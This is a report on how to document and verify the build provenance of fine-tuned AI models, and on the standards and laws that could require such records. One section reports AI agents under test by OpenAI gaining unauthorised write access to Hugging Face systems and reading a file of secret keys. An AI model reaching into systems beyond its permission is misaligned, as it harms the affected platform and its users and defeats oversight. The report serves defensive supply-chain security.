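A statistical comparison measures how much reruns normally differ and checks whether the published model falls within that range. Suppose the company retrains its adapter five times on clean machines and the five versions answer between 81% and 85% of refund questions correctly. If the published model scores 70%, something probably went wrong in its run. This could catch a serious bug or crude sabotage, but a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase could leave the score at 83%. The normal range can also be very wide, as Pham and colleagues found for single classes. Five reruns are affordable for an adapter but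 not for a base model's pretraining.

With trusted hardware, the chip signs a measurement of the code that ran, and a dishonest or compromised administrator who controls the rest of the machine shouldn't be able to forge it. The chip would still sign the measurement if that code included a backdoored package. But the measurement would be a reliable record of what was there, so once PyPI announced the bad release, the company could find out whether its model had been exposed.

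### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, dates their access from 11 to 13 July, about two and a half days. Most people would get the support-desk model from the company's hub, so the obvious worry was that someone had altered the models stored there.

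Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the demo programs that people host on the site. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own container images and published packages, which it describes as "verified clean". The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models.

A longer report, 23 pages according to Fortune (2026), followed on 27 July. According to the blog, the agents had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, container image or package that had shipped. The blog cautions that this does not show that nobody could have changed anything. Stored models were probably unaffected, but the public evidence for that is Hugging Face's own review.

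Outsiders could have used hashes to test that conclusion. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash in June could download the file again in late July and compare. Hugging Face could do the same for every stored file, as long as it used hashes kept where the intruders couldn't alter them. Models uploaded during the intrusion have no earlier hash, so they could be checked only against the publishers' own copies. At the 2025 rate of about 3,100 new repositories a day, that would be roughly 7,750 repositories.

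A signature from the publisher would have been more convenient, because downloaders wouldn't have needed to save anything in advance. They could have checked a signed model on 14 July without knowing whether the hub had been secure that week. If the publisher kept its signing identity separate from its hub account, a stolen upload token wouldn't have let an intruder sign models as the publisher. Token theft was a real concern, since Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens.

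Signatures made by the hub itself would have been weaker evidence. The blog reports that the agents read a secret file containing 136 keys. Nothing suggests that any were for signing models, but if a hub kept long-lived signing keys among its secrets, a breach like this would cast doubt on every signature made with them. Sigstore's short-lived certificates and public log would limit that damage, though an intruder who controlled the upload process could still make that process sign a bad file.

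An attested build record would have added little, because the danger was that someone would swap a finished file, and a signature is enough to detect that. But an intruder who replaced the support-desk model could easily have deleted its signature too, and a visitor who had never seen a signature on a model page would have had no reason to expect one.

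## What bill-of-materials standards ask for

A signature protects whatever record a publisher signs, even one that lists no libraries. Someone still has to decide what the record should include, and the standards for software bills of materials (SBOMs) are the obvious place to look for guidance.

A standard can provide a field for a fact, recommend filling it in, or require it. Hugging Face's model card header, for example, has a field for training hardware, but few uploaders seem to fill it in. A file format can enforce a requirement because software can reject a file that lacks the field. Government guidance is only a recommendation unless a law or contract makes it binding, even if its title contains the word "minimum".

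CISA names two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. In 2026, governments published two lists of what an SBOM should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released its minimum elements for AI systems on 12 May, and CISA and 17 partner agencies released theirs, for all software, on 29 July. The table shows how the formats and lists treat the TRL release used to train the support-desk adapter.

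| | Place for the TRL release | Recommended | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Yes, under "formulation" | Yes, in a separate guide | No |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Yes, through the optional Build profile | Left to the user | No |
| G7 list for AI | Only a general text element | As an example | No |
| July 2026 list for all software | No, because the finished model runs without TRL | No | No |

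### CycloneDX

CycloneDX is a project of OWASP, whose generator produced the 97,940 bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues scored. Its latest release is version 1.7, from October 2025, according to OWASP CycloneDX. Version 2.0 was due in autumn 2026, and OWASP CycloneDX expects Ecma International, the standards body that publishes the format, to approve it in December (*CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*).

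In CycloneDX, a model is a component, like a library, with its own name, version and identifier. Its model card section records the type of learning, the datasets and the known limitations, but has no field for training software. A pedigree section, added in 2019, lists the earlier versions or models that a component came from.

In CycloneDX, TRL belongs in the formulation section, which describes how people created, trained and tested a component. CycloneDX added this section in June 2023, along with its first support for AI. A company that trained a model with TRL 0.11.1 can list the library there with the identifier pkg:pypi/trl@0.11.1, next to the steps and settings of the training run. TRL doesn't belong in the main list of components, because that list covers what a product contains.

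OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, describes a machine-learning bill of materials as typically covering libraries and frameworks with their exact versions, as well as the operating system and GPUs used for training. Its worked examples identify models more precisely than most model cards do. The entry for Alibaba's Qwen-7B includes the full commit hash of the Hugging Face repository, and each quantised GGUF file in a repository can have its own entry. However, one example gives the same model two identifiers with different commit hashes, an easy mistake to make when typing these records by hand.

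The formulation section is optional. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires the name and version of the format, but not the document's serial number. A file with just the two required entries is a valid bill of materials, even though it lists no components.

Version 2.0 would record the basis for each claim, including the technique and tool behind it, the confidence in it, and who made it. One document could then hold different parties' claims about the same model. For instance, if an outsider worked out the llama.cpp release by requantising the company's model, that estimate could appear beside the stranger's own entry without replacing it. OWASP CycloneDX presents every new capability as an addition that leaves the format's smallest documents as small as before, so build information will presumably remain optional.

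### SPDX

SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. The scope of version 3.0.1 includes software, build information, AI models and datasets (SPDX, 2024). In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that features might change. The candidate revises the AI and dataset parts and increases the number of relationship types between entries from 59 to 76, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, slides by Bennet (2026), who co-chairs SPDX's AI group. The project's *News & Announcements* page (SPDX, 2026) mentions no final version up to mid-October.

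The SPDX format is divided into profiles, which are sets of fields for particular purposes. According to the SPDX project, the AI profile covers a model's type, limitations, training methods, data handling and energy use. The Build profile covers the type of build, the source and hash of its configuration, its parameters, its start and end times, and its environment variables. The Build profile's fields are similar to the entries in SLSA provenance.

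SPDX records each library as a separate package rather than in a Build field, and links it to the build through a relationship. For the support-desk adapter, the training run would be a build, linked to the package "TRL 0.11.1" by the relationship usesTool and to the adapter's weights by hasOutput. SPDX also lets an author mark a dependency as belonging to the build or to runtime, so it can record that the model depended on one release of PyTorch during training and that vLLM now depends on another.

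A person trying to record TRL might easily choose the wrong profile. SPDX's *Areas of Interest* introduces the AI profile as a list of the software components and dependencies associated with an AI system, but most of its fields describe the model itself. The closest fit is a free-text field about training. If the company entered "trained with TRL 0.11.1" there, a person could read it, but a program checking package versions against a list of bad releases would probably miss it.

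The Build profile is also optional. The conformance rules in a beta of SPDX 3.0 made only the Core and Software profiles mandatory, so a document could follow the standard and describe a model without including any information about how it was made.

Tools may fill in some of these fields automatically. Pitloom, which SPDX announced in October 2026, generates SPDX documents for Python applications and AI models by reading Python project files and formats such as safetensors. It would extract little from the company's merged weights, since their header usually contains only a label for PyTorch. The company's training project would be a better source if its project file lists TRL, though that file may give a range of versions instead of the one installed.

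### The G7 list for AI

Experts from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, working with the European Commission, wrote the AI list between August 2025 and February 2026. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. The working group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI nevertheless congratulates its partners on adopting "minimum requirements".

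The introduction to the models cluster raises hopes of a build record, because it promises to describe "for each model how its weights were produced". The individual elements deliver less than that. Software appears in several of them, for different reasons:

| G7 element | What it covers | What fits from the support-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Model training properties | Training techniques, such as supervised learning, fine-tuning stages or learning from human feedback | "LoRA fine-tuning on example answers" |
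| Model description | Capabilities, limitations and lineage, with libraries and development frameworks among the examples | PyTorch, Transformers, PEFT and TRL, if the company chooses to list them |
| Dataset dependency relationship | Software used to create, modify and maintain a dataset | The script that filtered the conversations |
| Infrastructure software | Software needed to deliver and run the AI system | vLLM on the company's servers |
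| System components | Models, databases and other software included in the system | The merged model and the support site's own code |

So the list covers the script that deleted conversations containing card numbers, but not the library used to train on the remaining conversations. The working group doesn't explain the difference. A reader can reasonably take "libraries" in the model description to include TRL, but the list's examples are described as illustrative, so a company that left TRL out would still have followed the guidance.

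Some elements also allow less precise answers than others. A supplier can fill in the training properties with a link to a model card. If the card still has the "Framework versions" list that Hugging Face's tools write, a person who follows the link will find the Transformers release. A program that searches 400 bills of materials for that release will miss it if they contain only links.

The list covers lineage better. Its description element includes the predecessor model in a model's history, and counts models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning, which is broader than the choices in Hugging Face's header. The list also includes a version and an identifier for each model. Commit hashes are among the suggested identifiers, and one would show exactly which base model the company started from.

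For the laptop, the G7 list clearly covers the llama.cpp release that runs the 4-bit file. It covers the release that quantised the file only if llama.cpp counts as one of the libraries in the example.

### The July 2026 list for all software

CISA's July document replaces NTIA's 2021 list. It has 17 data fields and six practices, and it applies to all software, including AI. It does not cover AI-specific fields, for which CISA refers readers to the G7 list.

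Neither list covers TRL, because the July document defines a dependency as a relationship in which "one component is necessary for the operation of the other", and a model doesn't need TRL to operate. The 2021 list was less explicit, and CISA narrowed the wording to cover the least information that an organisation needs to assess a component's risks. The SBOM for the company's support site would list PyTorch, because vLLM needs it, but it would give the release installed on the server, which someone could easily mistake for the release used in training.

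This definition suits an SBOM's main purpose, which is finding exploitable flaws in running software. If every SBOM listed the hundred or more packages in a training container, security teams would get alerts about code that the product doesn't run.

An SBOM should list every component, including transitive ones, so that a recipient who doesn't find a component can conclude that a newly reported vulnerability in it doesn't affect them. Suppose a customer hears about the gradient accumulation error and searches the support site's SBOM for Transformers. If it is absent, or listed as a recent release that vLLM installed, the customer would decide that the product is safe. That conclusion would be right for an ordinary security flaw, but it could be wrong for a bug that changed the model's weights in September 2024.

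Changing the definition would probably do more harm than good. The formulation section in CycloneDX and the Build profile in SPDX already let authors list build software separately from a product's contents, so guidance could ask for the build record there without changing the main list. CISA or the G7 agencies could also warn readers that they can't use an SBOM without a build record to rule out a fault introduced in training.

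Both documents include an element for the stage at which an SBOM was generated, such as before, during or after the build. For a model, this element could show whether the record was made during training or from the uploaded files. But both documents define a build as a process that makes source code executable, which training doesn't do. A company documenting a model would have to stretch the term or use a more specific label, such as "during training", which the element allows.

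### Objections to the G7 list

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman liked much of the G7 list but found many of its clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define in a specific, cross-organization fashion". Friedman's later memo with Leiserson lists security controls and the properties of a model's inputs and outputs as examples of open-ended elements. Two companies could describe the same filter on a chatbot's answers so differently that software couldn't match the descriptions.

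Friedman and Leiserson also object that optional elements can't set a minimum, and that the agencies drew up the list without the open consultation used for the 2021 SBOM elements. Friedman made the first point more bluntly, saying "These aren't the minimum elements," in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*.

Others were more positive. Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats told CyberScoop that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and provides a missing baseline, though it deals poorly with how systems behave while running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber called it a strong step but wondered how easily organisations could apply it. Both have built AIBOM generators, so they know the practical problems and stand to gain from demand for such tools. None of the objections CyberScoop reported concerned training software.

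The objection about measurement does not apply to library versions. "Transformers 4.45.0" means the same thing everywhere, a package identifier can express it exactly, and a program can collect it automatically. By Friedman's standard, library versions are better candidates for a minimum list than most of what the G7 agencies included.

Friedman and Leiserson's shorter proposed list leaves out the processing history of datasets, including cleaning and filtering, because they consider it not well defined in 2026. The closest G7 element is the one that clearly covers the company's filtering script. Recording the script's commit hash would avoid most of this problem, since the hash identifies the exact code without an agreed vocabulary for what the code does. The hash would be less useful to a customer who can't see the script.

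Nigel Douglas of Cloudsmith, which sells package-management software, told SecurityWeek that "documentation applied retrospectively doesn't reconstruct origin". Douglas has a commercial reason to favour automatically generated documentation, but his point holds for training libraries, because nobody has shown how to recover their versions from finished weights.

### A build record for the support-desk model

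The following record traces the stranger's 4-bit file back to the base model. The version numbers and other values are invented but plausible for a company that trained its adapter in September 2024 and merged it the next spring. In the CycloneDX column, "formulation" means an entry in the formulation section for a tool, a setting or a time. In the SPDX column, "build" means a field of the Build profile, and each step has its own build.

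| Field | Value | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 | Does the G7 list ask for it? | Could the stranger fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file itself | support-desk-Q4_K_M.gguf, with its SHA-256 hash | Component identifier and hash | Package or file, with its hash | Yes | Yes |
| Direct parent | The company's merged model, commit a41f7c2 | Pedigree | descendantOf | Yes, as lineage | Yes, if noted at download |
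| Base model | The 8-billion-parameter base, commit 5206a32 | Pedigree | descendantOf | Yes, as lineage | Name only, if the company's card gives it |
| Training data | Filtered support conversations, with the file's hash | Model card, datasets | trainedOn | Yes | No |
| Filtering script | filter_tickets.py, commit 81d2c0a | Formulation | usesTool | Yes, under datasets | No |
| Training method | LoRA fine-tuning on example answers | Model card, with details in formulation | Information about training | Yes | Only if the company's card gives it |
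| Gradient accumulation | 8 steps | Formulation | Build parameter | As an example | No |
| PyTorch and CUDA | 2.4.1, compiled for CUDA 12.1 | Formulation | usesTool | As an example | No |
| GPU driver | 550.90.07 | Formulation | usesTool | No | No |
| Transformers and Tokenizers | 4.45.0 and 0.20.0 | Formulation | usesTool | As an example | No |
| PEFT | 0.13.0 | Formulation | usesTool | As an example | No |
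| TRL | 0.11.1 | Formulation | usesTool | As an example | No |
| Training dates | 27–28 September 2024 | Formulation | Build start and end | No, only the latest update | No |
| Software for the merge | Transformers 4.50.0, PEFT 0.15.0 | Formulation | usesTool | As an example | Transformers only, from config.json |
| llama.cpp release | b5060 | Formulation | usesTool | As an example | Yes |
| Quantisation settings | Q4_K_M, no importance matrix | Formulation | Build parameter | No | Yes |

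Both formats can record all sixteen entries. The G7 list explicitly includes six, mentions seven more only in its examples, and leaves out three. The stranger could complete four and fill in parts of another three if the company's files and card were good enough. Only the company could supply the other nine, including the TRL release and the accumulation setting.

The table has more than the nine items listed for a model card, because a machine-readable record can carry more detail without becoming hard to read. It still omits transitive packages, but the company could add the hash of its lockfile, which lists them.

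The merge has its own entry so that nobody mistakes its Transformers release, the one in config.json, for the release used in training.

### Unknown, withheld and none

Under the July document's rule on coverage, a reader might take a blank entry in such a record to mean that the model had no such dependency. CISA therefore asks authors to state when information is missing and whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The 2021 list had only a general category of "known unknowns". Under the new document, organisations may also treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential details about a component.

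For the support-desk file, the entries could look like this:

| Situation | What to write |
|---|---|
| The stranger sees a "trl" tag but no release | TRL, version unknown to the author of this record |
| The stranger has no idea what software trained the model | Training software unknown to the author of this record |
| config.json lists Transformers 4.50.0 | Transformers 4.50.0 at last save; training version unknown |
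| The company won't identify its training data | Withheld by the company, with an address for questions |
| The stranger used no importance matrix | None |

The formats handle these cases unevenly. Since 2021, CycloneDX has let an author mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown. SPDX has a NOASSERTION marker, but version 2.3 allowed it when the author had looked and found nothing, hadn't looked, or had deliberately given no information. An author who wants to follow CISA's distinction should also add an explanation.

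Search software also has to account for the marker. A search for models trained with Transformers before 4.46 should return records with an unknown version as well as the matches, because those models need checking too. A program that simply compares version numbers may skip every entry without one.

CISA expects a new SBOM for each new build, but it accepts one that links to other SBOMs, provided the recipient can open them all. So the stranger could write a short record of the conversion and link to an SBOM that the company published with the merged model, instead of copying the company's entries. The link should include a hash of the company's SBOM. If the company later deletes its repository, the nine entries that only it could supply will be lost unless somebody kept a copy.

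## Laws, purchasing rules and hub rules that could require the record

The SBOM standards don't require the support-desk company to record its TRL release, but a law, a customer, a company's own security team or the hub could. To help the person with the laptop, a rule would have to cover the libraries used in training, let outsiders see the record and apply to a stranger who uploads files for free. The first four rows of the table are existing laws, and the last three are rules that companies or hubs could set themselves.

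| Source of the rule | Who writes the record | Who may see it | Does it cover build libraries? | Does it reach a volunteer's free upload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Authorities on request, and firms that build on the model | No, only software needed to use the model | Almost never |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Authorities | Partly, as third-party tools | Only through firms that want to use the file |
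| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | Authorities on request | No | No |
| US medical-device law | The device maker | The regulator | Probably not | No |
| Supply contract | The supplier | The customer | If the contract asks | No |
| Company admission policy | Whoever brings the model in | The company | If the policy asks | Only by refusing the file |
| Hub upload rule | The uploader or their tools | Everyone | If the hub asks | Yes |

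### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act this summer, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change these dates.

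The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a developer to keep two sets of documentation. One goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and Annex XI lists its contents. The other is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and Annex XII lists its contents.

Annex XII of the EU AI Act (*Annex XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the versions of software "related to the use of" the model. That includes the Transformers release a customer needs to load the weights, but not the TRL release used to train them.

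The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has the same gap. The form is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) links it to both annexes. Its software entry covers the programs, with versions, "required to use the model", and only companies building on the model receive it. Authorities instead receive a description of the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words. The form's sample answer names the optimiser, the loss function and the number of passes over the data, but no library.

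Authorities also receive the training time in GPU-days, broken down by type of GPU. An official could learn that a developer used 200,000 GPU-days on Nvidia H100s and still not know which PyTorch release ran on them.

The form covers lineage better. A developer who has modified other general-purpose models must name them, with versions if there are several. The form also has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash, but that entry goes only to authorities, not to the companies that have a file to compare with the hash.

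The Commission could close the gap without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend both annexes as technology develops. Adding a few words to Annex XII would extend it to software used to train the model as well as software needed to use it. Companies would then get this information fairly quickly, since the code gives developers 14 days to supply documentation and recommends publishing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

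The documentation duties would affect few models on a public hub, however. Article 53 exempts developers from both sets of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. It may also exclude open-weight models whose licences restrict use, because the documentation form lists such licences separately from free and open-source ones. If the support-desk model's base had such a licence, its developer might have to write the documentation, but the required software entry would still leave out the training libraries.

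The company and the stranger are very unlikely to count as developers of a general-purpose model. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Someone who modifies such a model is presumed to be the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold.

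artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the lowest bar at a third of 10²³ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the company trained on a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times, its run took

6 × (8 × 10⁹ weights) × (3 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is less than a two-hundredth of that bar. The stranger did no training at all. Even a company that passed the bar would have to document only its own modification.

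### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act requires more from providers of high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment or credit scoring and safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as it stood before this summer's amendments, requires a description of how the provider developed the system, including, where relevant, any pre-trained systems or tools supplied by third parties and how the provider used, integrated or modified them.

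TRL is a third-party tool, so this is the EU requirement most likely to make a provider document a training library. It doesn't clearly require a version. A separate entry lists "the versions of relevant software or firmware", but it is in the general description of the system, next to the hardware the system runs on and the ways it reaches customers, so a provider could reasonably read it as covering only the software in the finished system. The annex also lists data-cleaning methods, which would cover the company's filtering script.

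A support-desk model that answers questions about refunds is probably not high-risk. If another firm uses it to screen job applicants, that firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider and the supplier of a model or tool to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs to comply.

People who publish components under a free and open-source licence don't have to make such agreements, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Recital 89, which explains the reasoning behind the rule, encourages developers of other open-source components to write model cards. If the 4-bit file still counts as a general-purpose model, the recruitment firm would need a written agreement with the stranger. An anonymous uploader is unlikely to sign one, so a cautious firm would get the model from the company instead.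 That gives the company, but not the stranger, a reason to keep good records.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legal 500 explains that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

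Technical standards could turn "tools provided by third parties" into a list that an auditor can check. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard to support the high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. CycloneDX 2.0 would help an auditor, but its build entries will probably stay optional.

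### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The glossary entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* says the SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers must show it to market authorities on reasoned request but don't have to publish it.

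It is unclear whether a bare weights file is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) quotes the legal definition of software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". A safetensors file holds numbers and a few labels, which a separate program has to read, so it probably doesn't qualify. A pickle file can contain instructions that run on loading, so it is more likely to qualify. The FAQ has no question about AI models. In its July 2026 guidance, the Commission left the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

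The answer makes little difference to the build record. Springlex (2024) reproduces the Act's definition of an SBOM, which covers components "included in" a product's software. If the company sold a support program that contained the model and that customers installed on their own computers, its SBOM would have to list the program's main libraries, which don't include TRL. The Act is even less likely to apply to the company's actual support site, because it generally excludes software that customers use remotely unless that software supports a product they have installed.

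The Act mostly exempts volunteers. Under the guidance, someone who gives away open-source software without charging for it or making money from it in other ways hasn't placed it on the market, even if the page has a donation link. A manufacturer that includes free components in its own product has to exercise due diligence over them, so questions about a volunteer's model would go to the manufacturer first.

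### The United States and India

US federal agencies had been collecting signed statements from software suppliers about their security practices, and could also ask for SBOMs. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the memos that made those statements mandatory and left each agency to judge its own risks, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The 2021 executive order on SBOMs remained in effect. An agency could still require a build record in a contract, but no general rule would require it to.

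Makers of internet-connected medical devices have a firmer duty: since March 2023, they have had to include an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration to sell a device. The agency can refuse an application with a poor SBOM. If a scanner contained a model, its SBOM would have to list the software needed to run that model. The library used to train the model could easily be missing, because it isn't a component of the scanner.

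The US Commerce Department's first version of its connected vehicle rule would have required importers and carmakers to submit a bill of materials each year, but the department dropped this requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule, in force since March 2025, requires companies to certify that they have checked their supply chain and to keep supporting documents, which may include a software bill of materials, in case the department asks for them. A similar arrangement would work for records of training environments.

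India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has guidelines on bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software, and CISA describes them as outlining requirements. CERT-In is also one of CISA's partners on the July 2026 list, which doesn't cover training libraries.

### Contracts

A customer can ask for records that no law requires. The law firm Foley gives the example of a manufacturer whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after a supplier updates the model. The cause could be the training data, a compromised file, a vulnerable library or ordinary drift, and the manufacturer may be unable to tell which without records.

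Foley recommends that contracts require an AI bill of materials and a provenance package that includes the model's training and fine-tuning history. Suppliers would update both after retraining or changing components and vouch for their accuracy. Customers would have audit rights if bad documentation contributed to a failure. Suppliers would also have to obtain the same information from their subcontractors.

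These terms could still leave the TRL release unrecorded, because a supplier can describe its fine-tuning in detail without naming the software. Friedman and Leiserson's draft wording has the same weakness. A contract could avoid this by requiring the supplier to list every package installed in the environments where it trained, merged or converted the model, with each package's exact version and a hash of the package file. Such a clause would fit well in the voluntary model contract terms that the AI Office may publish for suppliers to high-risk systems.

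For details that a supplier won't disclose, Foley suggests an independent security review or escrow, in which a third party holds the information and releases it under agreed conditions. Escrow would suit the company's lockfile because competitors and attackers wouldn't see it, and customers could still search it for a bad release if the company went out of business.

Requiring a record by contract does not make the record accurate. Foley warns that a supplier's own statements may not be sufficient evidence for litigation or a forensic investigation. Important customers could ask for an attestation signed by the training platform, though few small suppliers could provide one today. The duty to pass requirements down the supply chain also stops at any model downloaded for free, because there is no contract with its publisher.

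### Refusing undocumented models

Companies can also control which models their own systems will load. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes such a check on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs containers) with no outside network connection. The cluster accepts model weights only if they come from an internal registry, carry the operator's signature, and have a signed AI bill of materials that declares an approved licence.

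Mikhalev tests the rules with seven workloads, one that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse. The cluster refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key because its bill of materials declared a GPL licence that the site doesn't allow. It also refused a model with no bill of materials.

A company could use the same mechanism for build libraries, for instance by refusing any model trained with a Transformers release before 4.46. If the developers of a training library announced that a release was bad, the security team could add that release to the policy and block affected models the next time anyone tried to load them.

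In Mikhalev's design the operator signs the bill of materials, so the check proves that someone inside the company has vouched for the record, whatever its original source. An engineer who wants the stranger's 4-bit file would have to write the bill, and would know the llama.cpp release at best. If the policy refuses every unknown version, the engineer has a strong reason to enter a plausible guess. A better policy would accept "unknown" and require extra tests on the model before customers use it. Companies could relax the testing requirement for models that only summarise internal documents.

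### The case for a hub rule

Of these options, only a hub rule would cover strangers who upload models. No large hub is known to refuse uploads that lack a build record, so the arguments below are mostly predictions. Users in Ajibode and colleagues' survey liked the idea of such a rule.

The best argument for a rule is that uploaders could comply with almost no extra work. Transformers, TRL and PEFT already write version lists into the free text of model cards. Hugging Face could add a header field for the same list and have its libraries fill it in. Users could then search the site by version, and GGUF-my-repo, which copies the header, would carry the list into the converted file's card. That service could also add which llama.cpp code it is running. For people who quantise at home, llama.cpp could write its release into the GGUF file, and the hub could read it from there.

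An upload check could then warn about a blank field or block the upload. It could also catch simple mistakes, such as a version number that never existed on PyPI or a library release that came out after the upload. Uploaders would be responsible only for their own step and would link to the parent model for the rest, as under SLSA's rule for builds.

Registries can enforce such requirements. Developers still publish on Maven Central even though it requires signatures and checksums, but few add an SBOM, which is optional.

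### The case against, and a possible compromise

The main objection to compulsory fields is that they lead to false entries, which do more harm than blanks. In the earlier example of 400 models, 80 had no record, and on average those 80 included one of the five affected models. Suppose that under a hub rule, training tools fill in the field correctly for 60 of the 80, and the uploaders of the other 20 have to fill it in by hand.

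| Rule | Models to check | Chance of missing an affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Field optional, 80 left blank | 84 | None |
| Field compulsory, 20 uploaders enter the newest release without checking | About 5 | About 1 in 4 |
| Field compulsory, 20 uploaders choose "unknown" | About 25 | None |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a hub should accept "unknown". It should also mark whether software or a person filled in each entry, so that people searching for a bad release can recheck the hand-typed ones. Neither measure stops someone from lying, because the hub can't check the stated versions against the weights.

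The burden on volunteers is a weaker objection if tools fill in most of the record. With about 3,100 new repositories a day, one minute of typing for each would take uploaders about 52 hours a day in total. That is little time per person, but publishers already give lack of time as their main reason for poor documentation. Those with unusual software would also have to type the most, since a hobbyist who wrote a training program from scratch, for example, has no library that fills in the field automatically.

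A strict rule could also push models to sites with no rules, and if someone later copied a model back to the hub, its history would be lost. The number of uploaders who would leave is unknown. Warnings would drive away fewer people than rejected uploads, and the hub could start with warnings to see how many fields stay blank after its tools begin filling them in.

Hubs could spare most volunteers by applying the rule only to popular models. A threshold of 100 downloads would exempt about 97% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot. But a model becomes popular after it is built, when the container may be gone, so the tools would have to write the record for every model at build time. The hub could ask for hand-typed answers later, once a model passed the threshold. Uploaders of older models would often have to answer "unknown".

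If the conversion service filled in the record, a rule like that would not make the stranger's upload take any longer. The upload's page would list the llama.cpp release, and the TRL version if the company's header included one.
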